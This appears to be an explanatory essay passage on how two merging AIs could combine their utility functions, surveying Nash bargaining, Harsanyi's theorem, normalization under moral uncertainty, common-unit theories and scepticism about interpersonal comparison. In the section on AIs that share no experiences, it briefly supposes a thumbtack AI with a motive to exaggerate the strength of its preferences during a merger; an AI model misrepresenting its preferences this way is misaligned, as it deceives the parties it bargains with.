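The AIs can avoid Dai's conclusion by tossing the coin before they merge, as a user named cousin it proposes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Two merging AIs would want to reach the Pareto frontier, since otherwise some other merger would be better for both, and they would bargain over which point to aim for. They toss coins to decide which expected-utility maximiser to become if that point lies on a flat stretch of the frontier, but need no coin if the frontier curves there.

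A and B could choose *k* at random, with a 71% chance of 1.4 and a 29% chance of 1.5. At 1.4 the merged agent chooses outcome 1, by 1.42 to 1.40, and at 1.5 it chooses outcome 4, by 1.50 to 1.45. A and B then have the same expected utilities before the draw as Nash's rule gives them. Once *k* is drawn, the merged agent maximizes one fixed sum and so satisfies all the expected-utility axioms. The paperclip and staple AIs can do the same with a fair coin.

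The procedure still has a drawback for anyone who wants the pair of AIs, and not only the agent they build, to rank lotteries consistently. Nash's product is higher for outcome 1 than for outcome 4, so by the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, replacing a 29% chance of outcome 1 with a 29% chance of outcome 4 should make the lottery worse. But the product rises from 0.30 to 0.36. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group's ranking obeys this axiom, so the theorem applies to the merged agent but not to the bargain that created it.

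The inconsistency would keep the merged agent from ever acting if it kept Nash's product as its goal. If it drew outcome 4, the product would be 0, compared with 0.36 for another toss, so it would toss again. If it then drew outcome 1, the product would be 0.30, which is still below 0.36, so it would toss once more. Replacing the product with the drawn weights prevents this, but the AI that lost the draw would still prefer a second one. Both AIs therefore have to bind themselves before they know the result. That seems feasible for AIs that can verify how their successor is built and hand over their resources to it, and much harder for parties that keep any power to back out.

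How often a merger would need a draw depends on whether frontiers are usually curved or flat. Cousin it expects realistic ones to be curved, because most agents care about more than their share of a single cake. Diminishing returns produce a curve, as does a large number of separate issues on which the agents can trade concessions, but all-or-nothing goals like those in Dai's case do not. Whatever the frontier's shape, constant weights are enough only if the AIs share the same beliefs, as *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* shows.

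### Bargaining between moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply Nash's rule to moral uncertainty by treating the theories as the bargainers. A person's credences become exponents, so that with credences *p* and *q* the rule maximises

(A(x) − *a*)^*p* × (B(x) − *b*)^*q*.

Splitting a theory into two identical copies and dividing its credence between them doesn't change the result, because exponents add when we multiply powers of the same number. The rule also avoids the double counting in the random dictator scale. If the paperclip and thumbtack AIs have exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 and get nothing without a deal, they divide the metal 60–40 instead of 69–31.

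The obvious difficulty is setting the disagreement point, because moral theories don't really negotiate and so there is no fact about what they would get if talks broke down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several substitutes, including each theory's worst available result, a random dictator, and doing nothing. The choice among them matters. In one of their examples, a grant-maker is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. Three applications are worth 10 and 10, 20 and 0, and 15 and 9 to the first and second theories respectively. A fourth, which would inject rats with random chemicals, is worth −50 and 0.

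With equal credences and each theory's worst available result as the disagreement point, Nash's rule picks the project worth 15 and 9 from the first three applications. Adding the rat experiment, which is not a serious contender, lowers the first theory's disagreement utility from 10 to −50, and the rule switches to the project worth 10 and 10. Nash's fourth condition does not prevent this switch because it assumes a fixed disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore see a reason to ignore dominated options when setting that point, and note that range and variance normalization can ignore them too.

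A badly placed disagreement point can also let a theory that the person barely believes determine the decision. Suppose a theory with 99% credence values two options at 1 and 0, while a theory with 1% credence values them at 0 and 1. If disagreement is worth −1,000 to the first theory and 0 to the second, Nash's rule picks the second theory's preferred option, because disagreement is so bad for the first theory that its bargaining position is very weak. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version that gives each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to their credence in it. This suggests a more natural disagreement point, at which each theory's share is spent as that theory recommends, but it works only for decisions about things that can be divided.

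People who are unsure whether to give to the poor or to animals often want to split their donation. Nash's rule can justify this even when neither cause has diminishing returns, whereas maximizing a weighted sum cannot. But under Nash's rule, tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one cause is just as good as splitting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would accept the coin toss. If they are right, the rule doesn't capture what attracts people to splitting.

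Their other main objection matters more for a merger. Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which puts far more weight on the donation, and common-sense morality, which puts far more weight on not killing.

| Choice | Value to total utilitarianism | Value to common-sense morality |
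|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny applies Nash's rule to the two decisions together, she picks the compromise worth 9 to each theory. If she applies it to each decision separately, she tosses a fair coin both times, which gives each theory an expected value of 0. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this inconsistency heavily against the rule, because nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime at once. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of the normalized sum, but they left the question open in the version published in 2024.

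Two merging AIs can avoid Jenny's problem by bargaining once, over complete plans, and then giving the merged agent the weights that the bargain implies. In Jenny's case, the two theories gain equally from the compromise, so the implied weights are equal. An agent that adds the two theories' values with equal weights lets the two people die and funds the extinction work, even if it makes the decisions one at a time.

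## The view that a common unit exists

The rules so far use only the pattern of numbers in each agent's utility function and what each agent could get without a deal. They ignore what the utilities are about. Someone deciding which friend should get a spare concert ticket, by contrast, compares how much each friend loves Mozart. If such comparisons can be right or wrong, utilities already have a common unit, and the designers of a merged agent should try to discover it instead of choosing one.

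### Imagining another person's position

If everyone had the same tastes, you could tell how much a friend would enjoy a concert by asking how much you would enjoy it yourself. Tastes differ, but genes, education and experience presumably explain the differences. Harsanyi therefore adds these causes to the description of a person's situation. He writes person i's utility as V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ), where Aᵢ lists the person's available resources and Rᵢ lists the psychological characteristics that explain their tastes. V represents the laws of psychology, so it is the same function for everybody and its values share a unit.

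We don't know those laws, so Harsanyi relies on empathy to estimate V. *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) describes an observer who imagines living another person's life and adopts that person's preferences completely. Preferences between such imagined lives are called extended preferences. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives the example of Makena, who prefers meat to fish, and Laurence, who prefers fish to meat. An observer might compare eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes.

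Gambles over these lives supply a common unit. Suppose the observer has an even chance of being Makena or Laurence and doesn't mind whether both eat meat or both eat fish. Then Makena's gain from eating meat instead of fish must equal Laurence's loss. This is Harsanyi's test for comparing two gains to one person, applied to two people.

Another observer might not be indifferent. Harsanyi thought that fully informed observers would agree, because V is the same for everyone. Broome objects that this argument confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. For example, everyone might accept that a monk's upbringing would make anybody prefer a quiet life, but still disagree about whether it is better to be a monk with a monk's tastes or a politician with a politician's tastes. Greaves and Lederman also deny that everyone ultimately has the same extended preferences. If these preferences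 differ, someone has to combine them into one ranking. In a companion paper, Greaves and Lederman find that Arrow's independence condition causes trouble again when this is done.

Their main objection is that the method must override people's preferences about their own lives, leave a great many lives impossible to compare, or adopt an oddly holistic account of how preferences determine well-being. They conclude that people who equate well-being with satisfied preferences should find another basis for comparisons.

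Those who equate well-being with pleasure have an easier task, since they can compare people's feelings, perhaps through similarities between brain states. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If a concert raises Ann's happiness by twenty barely noticeable steps and Ben's by five, Ann gains four times as much. We could measure suffering in the same steps, counting downwards. This method assumes that a barely noticeable step matters equally to everyone, although a person who notices finer differences will have more steps between misery and bliss. It also measures happiness rather than preference. Parents can care a great deal about how their children will fare after the parents die, but they will never feel the result.

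### Moral theories that agree about some cases

The same approach can compare moral theories, using their content instead of an observer's empathy. MacAskill and colleagues consider two forms of utilitarianism that differ only in the value they give animals. One gives animals no value, and the other values an animal life at half a human life. It seems natural to assume that a human life is worth the same on both. A world with 100 humans then scores 100 on either theory, and adding 800 animals raises the score to 500 on the theory that counts them. If the only other option is an empty world, range normalization divides the values of the theory that counts animals by five. A human life is then worth a fifth of what it is worth on the humans-only theory, even though the theories differ only about animals.

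MacAskill and colleagues also argue that two theories can rank every gamble identically and still differ in how much is at stake. In their example, Sophie thinks the welfare of her family and friends matters more than that of strangers, then decides that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might conclude that her family and friends matter only as much as she thought strangers did, or that strangers matter as much as she thought her family and friends did. She should act the same way in both cases, but more is at stake in the second. They call the higher-stakes theory an amplified version of the other. Range and variance normalization must put both versions on the same scale, because their utilities have the same shape.

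MacAskill and colleagues argue that amplification can change what Sophie should do, which a sceptic might deny. If she also has some credence in a rival theory, the amplified version of utilitarianism would outweigh the rival more often. But that is true only if we can compare the two versions with the rival, so it doesn't show that such comparisons exist. Their better evidence is that Sophie could reasonably be disappointed to learn that her friends matter less than she thought, but would have no such reason for disappointment if she learned instead that strangers matter more.

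Agreement between theories is hard to turn into a general method. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli once suggested finding cases where two theories agree about the relative sizes of some differences in value, and treating those differences as equal across the two theories. MacAskill and colleagues test this on utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Suppose a life of *n* years is worth *n* to the utilitarian and √*n* to the prioritarian. Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live to 25 if someone saves her. Both theories imply that saving two lives is twice as good as saving one, so the method treats the value of one rescue as equal on both. One prioritarian unit (5 − 4) therefore equals nine utilitarian units (25 − 16). If Annie and Betty are instead 64 and would live to 73, the theories agree in the same way, but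 the method now makes one prioritarian unit equal to about 16.5 utilitarian units, which contradicts its first result.

### A scale that does not depend on any theory

MacAskill and colleagues instead propose a universal scale, based on a debate about whether everything in the universe could have been twice as massive. Some philosophers think that mass consists only of relations between objects, such as one being heavier than another. On their view, the doubled universe would be no different from ours, because all these relations would be the same. Others, including Brent Mundy, treat an object's mass as a property it has in itself, so the two universes would differ.

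On the universal-scale view, choice-worthiness is like mass on Mundy's account. If a moral theory is true, each option has a definite amount of choice-worthiness. We can compare the amounts an option would have if different theories were true, just as we can compare an object's mass in two possible universes. A theory and its amplified version are therefore different hypotheses.

This account explains what would make a comparison true, but not how to find out which comparisons are true. For that, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the usual methods of ethics, such as intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. Someone unsure how prioritarianism compares with utilitarianism can spread their credence over many amplifications of it. They should give almost none to an amplification on which an extra year of life for a typical person in a rich country is a million times as valuable as it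 is under utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues offer the account only to people who accept its assumption that moral properties exist.

### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

The fanaticism objection is that if some theories really have higher stakes than others, they can dominate the sum even when a person barely believes them. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. The right room contains one person, who will die without help. The left room has a 50% chance of containing four people. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which values going left at −1 and going right at −2. It has 1% credence in a theory of absolute duties, which values going left at −10,000 and going right at −1,000.

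The expected value is −100.99 for going left and −11.98 for going right, so the robot goes right, even though it has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which favors going left. It would go left only if its credence in the other theory were below about one in 9,000. If the duty were infinitely strong, any positive credence in that theory would make it go right.

MacAskill and colleagues accept some results of this kind, because they think a moral theory with high stakes should have more influence than its probability alone would give it. They compare this to a worry the physicist Edward Teller raised before the first atomic test, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was unlikely, but that didn't make the destruction of the planet any less bad.

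Infinite stakes are harder to accept. A person should have some tiny credence that any given option is infinitely right and some that it is infinitely wrong, which leaves the option's expected value undefined. MacAskill and colleagues point out that ordinary decisions face the same difficulty, since a person might give some credence to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter. They don't have a solution, but they expect one to cover both cases.

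They also suggest treating the scale itself as uncertain. An absolutist theory might value saving a life as much as utilitarianism does and treat a lie as infinitely bad, or it might agree with utilitarianism about how bad a lie is and treat saving a life as almost worthless. In their example, someone who gives the second comparison about a hundredth as much credence as absolutism should tell a lie that saves ten lives.

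Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the weighted sum, either by discarding extreme values before averaging or by ranking options by their weighted median. They prove that the median is never fanatical. But with only two theories, the median follows the one with more than half the credence, so, like Lockhart's rule, it can let a slight preference outweigh a murder. It avoids fanaticism by ignoring the stakes that a common unit was supposed to measure.

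### Two AIs that share no experiences

Most of these methods offer little to two AIs with unrelated designs. Harsanyi expected mistakes even about people from very different cultures, and he doubted he could ever judge how much pleasure others got from esoteric abstract art that did not appeal to him at all. Two AIs might have even less in common, and perhaps no feelings to compare. They could partly make up for this by inspecting each other's programs, which people cannot do. This might reveal all of an AI's preferences and their causes. But Harsanyi's method also needs V, which depends on the psychology that people share, and unrelated AIs might not share one.

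A common unit is more likely to exist if the AIs' goals overlap. Suppose one AI values only paperclips and another, built by modifying it, values paperclips and staples. If the modification left the value of a paperclip alone, engineers could use one paperclip as the common unit. This wouldn't work for an AI that wants only paperclips and an AI that wants only thumbtacks.

Fanaticism is also a more serious problem for a merger than for a person with moral doubts. The robot's owners might defer to an improbable theory because it could be true, but the paperclip AI does not suspect that thumbtacks might be what really matters. Even if the thumbtack AI proved that its preferences were 9,000 times as strong, the paperclip AI would have no reason to give up everything for them. The thumbtack AI would also have a motive to exaggerate, and its choices could not expose the exaggeration because they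 would be the same at any scale.

### A change that everyone values equally

Caradonna and Raines look for a common unit in the outcomes, so they don't need to know what anyone feels. Suppose each person's utility equals the number of loaves of bread they have plus some function of another good. The function can differ between people, but giving anyone one more loaf raises that person's utility by 1, so we can measure everyone's utility in loaves.

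Most preferences do not have this form, so Caradonna and Raines replace the loaf with any rule for changing one outcome into another. Write φₜ(x) for the result of applying *t* units of the change to outcome x. Applying zero units must do nothing, and applying two units and then three must have the same effect as applying five. The change is a common unit for a set of utility functions if

*u*(φₜ(x)) = *u*(x) + *t*

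for every agent's utility function *u*, every outcome x and every feasible amount *t*. Each agent must therefore prefer more of the change to less, and applying the same amount to two outcomes must never reverse an agent's preference between them. Choosing a unit for an agent that meets these conditions fixes its utility function completely, apart from an added constant. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that the resulting numbers measure anyone's happiness, only that a planner can consistently treat them as having the same unit.

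They then show that a planner who meets four conditions must rank outcomes by adding such utilities. First, the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities in those two outcomes. Second, if nobody is worse off in one outcome and somebody is better off, that outcome ranks higher. Third, swapping people's utility functions doesn't change the ranking. Fourth, the ranking also stays the same after multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number or adding a constant to any person's utilities. The first three are versions of Arrow's conditions, and the last lets the planner compare differences in utility but not levels.

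With two people, an outcome that gives them utilities of (1, 0) must tie with one that gives (0, 1), because swapping the people turns one into the other. Adding 5 to the first person's utilities and 3 to the second person's cannot break the tie, so (6, 3) ties with (5, 4). The same argument works for any amounts, so outcomes with equal totals always tie, and an outcome with a higher total ranks higher. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved a similar theorem in 1977, but assumed that the utilities shared a unit. Caradonna and Raines add an account of when this is justified.

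### The gradient test

Caradonna and Raines use the gradients of utility functions to check whether the functions share a unit. A utility's gradient is an arrow whose components show how fast the utility rises as each feature of the outcome increases. A common unit exists only if, at every outcome, some direction of change raises all the utilities at a rate of exactly 1. No common unit exists if, at even one outcome, we can multiply the gradients by numbers that add up to 1, some of them possibly negative, and get a sum of zero. If every utility rose at a rate of 1 in some direction, the sum of the utilities weighted by those numbers would also rise at a rate of 1, but it cannot rise in any direction because its gradient is zero. If no outcome allows such numbers, a common unit exists, provided that the number of linearly independent gradients is the same at every outcome.

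Caradonna and Raines apply the test to three households that consume two goods. They measure each household's utility as the amount of money it would need to be equally well off at fixed reference prices. At one point the gradients are (2/3, 4/3), (4/3, 4/3) and (2, 1). Multiplying these by 6, −9 and 4, which add up to 1, and summing the results gives zero, so the utilities have no common unit even though all are in money. Their logarithms do have one, which is a proportional increase in both goods. Using logarithms instead can change policy. When two taxes raise the same revenue, the sum of the money measures is higher if the second good is taxed, while the sum of the logarithms is higher if the first is taxed.

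The test excludes much less with only two agents. The total can be zero only if the two gradients lie along the same line, which never happens for agents A and B in the six-outcome example. Their utilities therefore pass the test for any multiplier *k* applied to B's, so we cannot use it to choose *k*.

### Three rules from three units

We can use lotteries to show how the choice of unit determines *k*. Suppose the unit is a fixed amount of probability moved from outcome 6, which is worst for both agents, to some better outcome or lottery. The table gives each agent's gain from moving all the probability. We divide each agent's utilities by its gain, so *k* is A's gain divided by B's.

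| Move probability from outcome 6 to | A's gain | B's gain | *k* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 3.33 | Outcome 4 |
| 71% outcome 1, 29% outcome 4 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.43 | Tie |
| 59% outcome 1, 41% outcome 4 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1 | Outcome 1 |
| 50% outcome 1, 50% outcome 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 | Outcome 1 |

Each row gives a weighted sum of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem. Some moves help A almost exclusively and others help B almost exclusively, so we could get any positive *k* by choosing other moves. Caradonna and Raines conclude that Harsanyi's weights are undetermined because the unit is undetermined.

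Relative utilitarianism follows from a particular shift of probability. When the prizes are sums of money, all agents agree on which is best and which is worst, and moving probability from the worst to the best gives them all the same range. A and B have different favourites, but moving probability to the 59–41 lottery has the same effect because it takes both the same fraction of the way from worst to best.

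The Nash product needs a different kind of unit, a change that multiplies the probability of every outcome except the worst by the same factor. Suppose a lottery gives a 50% chance of outcome 1 and a 50% chance of outcome 6, the worst outcome. Raising the chance of outcome 1 to 55% increases both agents' expected utilities by a tenth. Equal percentage increases in utility are equal increases in its logarithm, so the logarithms of the agents' utilities share this unit. Adding these logarithms ranks lotteries in the same order as multiplying the original utilities, so a planner who maximises the sum also maximises the Nash product with outcome 6 as the disagreement point. Caradonna and Raines prove that in large groups with sufficiently varied preferences over lotteries, the only common units are moves of probability, proportional changes of this kind, and combinations of the two.

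This unifies the rules but doesn't remove the disagreement between them. Two thermometers give the same conversion wherever we compare them, but the "outside thing" that Luce and Raiffa wanted for utility is not unique, and different choices give different conversions. For A and B, moving probability to outcome 1 gives a conversion of 3.33, while moving it to an even lottery gives 0.77. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between units takes further economic or ethical argument. Rivals would also have a reason to argue about the choice, because the agent that values the unit more gets the smaller scale.

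### Agents with no change they both want

A common unit has to be something that every agent wants more of, so none exists if no change would please them all. This happens when two agents are exactly opposed, for example if each additional paperclip raises one AI's utility by a fixed amount and lowers another's by a fixed amount. Any change that raises one AI's expected utility then lowers the other's. Rescaling either AI's utilities doesn't help, because multiplying a loss by a positive number cannot turn it into a gain.

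On a 0–1 scale, the two AIs' utilities always add up to 1, so a merged agent that weights them equally has no preferences. Giving both utilities the same variance also makes their sum constant, at a different value. If the stronger AI's weight were 0.6 and the other's 0.4, the sum would be 0.4 plus 0.2 times the stronger AI's utility, so the merged agent would do what the stronger AI wanted, and no choice of scale would produce a compromise.

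These two AIs also have no reason to merge. A war would end with some number of paperclips, and any change in that number would help one AI and hurt the other by the same amount, so they cannot both expect to do better by avoiding war. With three or more agents, the same problem can arise without any two being exactly opposed. If three AIs are dividing a fixed stock of metal and each cares only about its own share, two of them can gain at the third's expense, but no change benefits all three.

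Rivals that would both rather merge than fight both want a lower chance of a fight. They could use a shift of one percentage point of probability from the fight to an agreement as their common unit. They would have to specify the agreement, and each AI's scale would depend on how much it gained from that agreement. If they chose the agreement that Nash's rule selects, they would get the scale that his bargain implies, but only after bargaining.

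## The view that no comparison is possible

Sceptics about comparison think there is no fact about whether one agent's gain is larger than another's, or whether more is at stake on one moral theory than on another. On their view, no normalization can be correct or incorrect. Two rivals can still agree on a common unit by bargaining, but that unit need not measure anything that existed before their deal, and sceptics think no unit could.

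### Robbins and Arrow on the missing test

The best-known statement of this view about people comes from Robbins (1932), who attacked a common argument for redistribution. According to that argument, the more income people have, the less they value an extra pound. A rich person therefore values an extra pound less than a poor person does, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility. Robbins objected that the premise is about how one person ranks different uses of money, while the conclusion compares two people's satisfactions.

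Robbins argued that observers can test whether A prefers one good to another by asking A or watching what A chooses, but they have no such test for whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction, neither can look into the other's mind, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction. Reading an AI's program doesn't seem to solve the problem either. If one AI stores its utilities as numbers up to 10 and another stores them as numbers up to 1,000, the difference reflects how someone wrote the software and is not evidence that the second AI cares more.

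Robbins thought that everyday comparisons of satisfaction rely on conventions that differ between societies. Democracies assume, for some purposes, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. If a visitor insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income, we might be indignant, but we could not refute him. Narens and Luce (1983) observe that people who get to know each other increasingly agree about whose preference is stronger. They suspect that this agreement is the main reason people believe in such comparisons, but think the inference is probably faulty. For example, two friends who both tacitly assumed that everyone's utility has the same range would always agree without having measured anything.

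Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), assumed that utility is not measurable "in any sense relevant to welfare economics". That left only each person's ranking of the options, and Arrow's impossibility theorem shows how little a group can do with rankings alone. Economists who had given up comparisons looked instead for changes that help someone and harm nobody. Arrow replied that this gives too little guidance, because many different changes can pass that test and society still needs a way to choose between them. For example, abolishing a tax on one good might benefit everyone if combined with suitable payments, but many different sets of payments would achieve this. Two AIs that both prefer merging to fighting face the same problem, because many different mergers would benefit both.

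There could be a fact about how two agents' utilities compare even if no test could reveal it. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) uses W. V. Quine's philosophy to separate the claim that there is no test from the claim that there is no fact. Quine held that all the possible evidence could fit several theories in physics even though one of them was true, but that when it fits several translations of a foreign language, there is no further fact about which is correct. Someone who identifies utility with pleasure can say that comparisons between people are like physics, since one person's pain could be worse than another's even if nobody could find out. The sceptic's case is much stronger if utility only represents preferences. Rescaling an agent's utilities leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, and it is hard to see what else could make a comparison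 true.

### Hausman's argument for the zero-one rule

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, agrees that utility only represents preferences, but argues that one way of comparing people is still possible. Suppose Ira and Jill each get the outcome they like least. Neither has their preferences satisfied at all, so neither can be less satisfied than the other. If each gets their favourite outcome, both are completely satisfied, so they are again equal. Saying that Jill's worst outcome is lower than Ira's would treat utility as something people have in varying amounts, beyond the satisfaction of their preferences. This argument leads to the zero-one rule (range normalization), which sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, and uses their choices between gambles to determine the utilities in between.

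Unlike most defenses of the rule, this argument does not appeal to fairness. It requires a best and a worst outcome, since without them every outcome is infinitely far from both ends of the scale. It also requires preferences over gambles, because if we know only the order in which Ira and Jill rank outcomes, we can compare their best and worst outcomes but none in between. Counting how many outcomes each person ranks below a given one would not help, because the count depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

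Hausman does not recommend the rule as a guide to what matters morally. The range covers everything a person has conceived of, so people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off than people who are not. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (Sevilla, 2009) gives another example. John and another person each have the life they would choose above all others, but John is depressed and the other person is happy. The zero-one rule counts them as equally well off, even if we could read both minds. Hausman concludes that well-being cannot consist in satisfying preferences, because morality requires comparisons of well-being and the only comparison that preferences support is a bad one.

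Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that other statistical rules also use only the agents' own utilities. This shows that preferences can generate more than one common scale, but it doesn't answer Hausman's point about what the scale would have to measure. In the six-outcome example, variance normalization gives A a range of 2 and B a range of 3.29. Going from no satisfaction to complete satisfaction would then be a bigger change for B than for A, which makes no sense if satisfaction is only how far up its own ranking an agent has got. Defenders of variance normalization would do better to say that their rule gives agents equal influence and is not meant to measure satisfaction.

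A more direct reply is that two glasses can both be full and still hold different amounts. Hausman would answer that utility, taken literally, measures only how full each glass is. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1996), a critical note on Hausman's paper, Weintraub argues that Hausman's case for the zero-one rule fails. Weintraub adds that if conceptions of well-being had to allow ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible conceptions would have trouble meeting this requirement too.

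### Whether moral theories have an exchange rate

Broome doubts that most moral theories can be compared. In *Climate Matters* (2012), which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord quote, he points out that each theory values a change in population in its own units, and that those units may not be comparable. If most theories have this problem, expected value can rarely help someone who is unsure which theory is true. Average and total utilitarianism are the usual example, and Brian Hedden has also argued that they cannot be compared. Matching their values in a world of one person leaves average utilitarianism with almost no influence, and Gustafsson finds every other exchange rate arbitrary and even less plausible.

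The best reply to Broome and Hedden is that one difficult pair of theories does not show that all pairs are incomparable. For example, two forms of utilitarianism that differ only about animals seem to agree on the value of a human life. Even with average and total utilitarianism, a person could divide their credence between several exchange rates. But this makes sense only if one of the rates could be correct, and a sceptic doubts that any could be.

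In 1996 Edward Gracely took the broader position that judgements made by different ethical theories are never comparable. One can reply that the theories are rival accounts of the same thing, the strength of a person's reasons. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord note that it makes sense to say we have much stronger reasons against murder than against lying. Someone who thinks all wrong acts are equally wrong will disagree, but can still understand the claim. Gustafsson answers that comparison doesn't require a shared scale, since currencies have exchange rates without any overarching currency. He thinks the problem is that moral theories lack a non-arbitrary exchange rate.

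Gustafsson and Olle Torpman also rejected all comparisons in 2014, when they defended following whichever theory one finds most credible. Critics say that this ignores what is at stake. Suppose a person has slightly more credence in Theory 1 than in Theory 2. Going up is worth 5 on Theory 1 and 1 on Theory 2, while going down is worth 4 on both. Going down looks better, because it gains three units on Theory 2 and loses only one on Theory 1. But multiplying Theory 1's values by ten changes nothing about the theory, and going down then loses ten units on it. The objection assumes that a unit on one theory is worth the same as a unit on the other, which neither theory implies.

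Gustafsson has since given the strongest reply to this defence. A method that makes no comparisons can do little in such cases except follow the slightly more credible theory. Like variance normalization, it can therefore recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every credible theory. Gustafsson now rejects the favourite-theory approach for this reason. This is a drawback of scepticism, but it doesn't show that scepticism is false, since an exchange rate may not exist even if we need one.

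### Following the favourite theory or the favourite option

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares the available methods using the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner and divides her credence between four theories. Human Welfare counts only people, Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but not clams, Animal Welfare counts all three, and No Pork forbids eating pork. The original example gives only the dishes that each theory permits and the order in which Kira enjoys them, so some of the lower places in the table are plausible assumptions.

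| Theory | Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry | Pork pie |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | Lentil curry | Linguine with clams | Pork pie |
| No Pork | 20% | Linguine and curry (tied) | – | Pork pie |

Under My Favourite Theory, Kira acts on the theory she finds most credible, so she orders the pork pie even though she is 60% sure that this is wrong. The method ignores her other theories, as well as how much better the pie is than the other dishes according to Human Welfare.

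The result also depends on how we count theories. Suppose someone has 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, with the 90% divided equally between ten versions. Each version has only 9%, so egoism wins. Gustafsson and Torpman propose counting two versions as one theory if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill objects that someone who is nearly certain of prioritarianism, but unsure how much extra weight to give the worse off, may still have to follow utilitarianism. The prioritarian versions could differ on some future choice, so each counts separately, even when they all agree about the present one. Gustafsson replies that if it seems obvious that we should count these versions as one theory, there must be a better way of counting theories, and the method could use it.

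My Favourite Option avoids the problem by choosing the option that is most likely to be permissible. The linguine has a 50% chance, the pie 40% and the curry 30%, so Kira orders the linguine. Tarsney points out in *Vive la Différence?* that this method ignores how far an option falls short of the best. It would treat a slightly less enjoyable dinner and the violation of an absolute prohibition as equally bad mistakes.

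### Voting on rankings

The Borda rule comes from voting theory and uses each theory's whole ranking. An option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. We multiply each score by the person's credence in the theory and add the results. In Kira's case, the pie scores 2 on Human Welfare and −2 on the other three theories, for a total of −0.4. The curry also gets −0.4, and the linguine wins with 0.8.

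The Borda rule needs only rankings, so it applies to theories that order options without implying how much better one is than another. A weighted sum cannot handle such theories. Where strengths of preference do exist, the Borda rule discards them and uses the number of options in between instead. If A and B have equal weight in the six-outcome example, outcome 1 scores 3 and outcome 4 scores 2. The scores would be the same if the four outcomes that B values at 0.3 were worth 0.01 or 0.99 to B. But if we add two more outcomes, each worth 0 to A and 0.9 to B, outcome 4 beats outcome 1 by 4 to 3, even though nobody would choose either new outcome over outcome 4. Hausman rejected this kind of counting as arbitrary. With only two options, the rule always follows the side with more credence, however much is at stake for the other.

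### A parliament of moral theories

Newberry and Ord try to take account of strength of preference without comparing it between theories, by developing an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates can propose new options, make deals, and trade votes on one question for votes on another. Each then casts one vote, believing that every option will win with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority therefore has a reason to bargain with a small minority, because it believes that each vote for an option it dislikes makes that option more likely to win. The delegates do not know that the option with the most votes actually wins, a rule that prevents an option with hardly any support from winning by luck.

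In a parliament of 100, Kira's theories have 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, since none of them would strongly object to it. But the curry is the worst dish according to Human Welfare, so that theory's 40 delegates would prefer any lottery over the three dishes to a guaranteed curry. They would agree to the curry only in exchange for something, such as votes on a question that matters more to them, so the choice of dinner depends on what else the parliament is voting on.

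A smaller case shows how bargaining can work without comparing utilities between agents. In the six-outcome example, suppose A and B have 50 delegates each. With no deal, each side votes for its favourite, so A expects 0.5 and B expects 0.65. If someone proposes a compromise worth 0.7 to each of them, all 100 delegates should vote for it. Each side only has to compare the compromise with the no-deal lottery on its own scale, so doubling B's utilities makes no difference.

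Suppose a second compromise is worth 0.6 to A and 0.8 to B. Both sides prefer either compromise to no deal, but A's delegates want the first and B's want the second. Newberry and Ord leave open how the delegates would settle this. If they had to choose one of the two by Nash's rule, they would pick the second, because the product of the two sides' gains over the lottery is 0.015, compared with 0.010 for the first.

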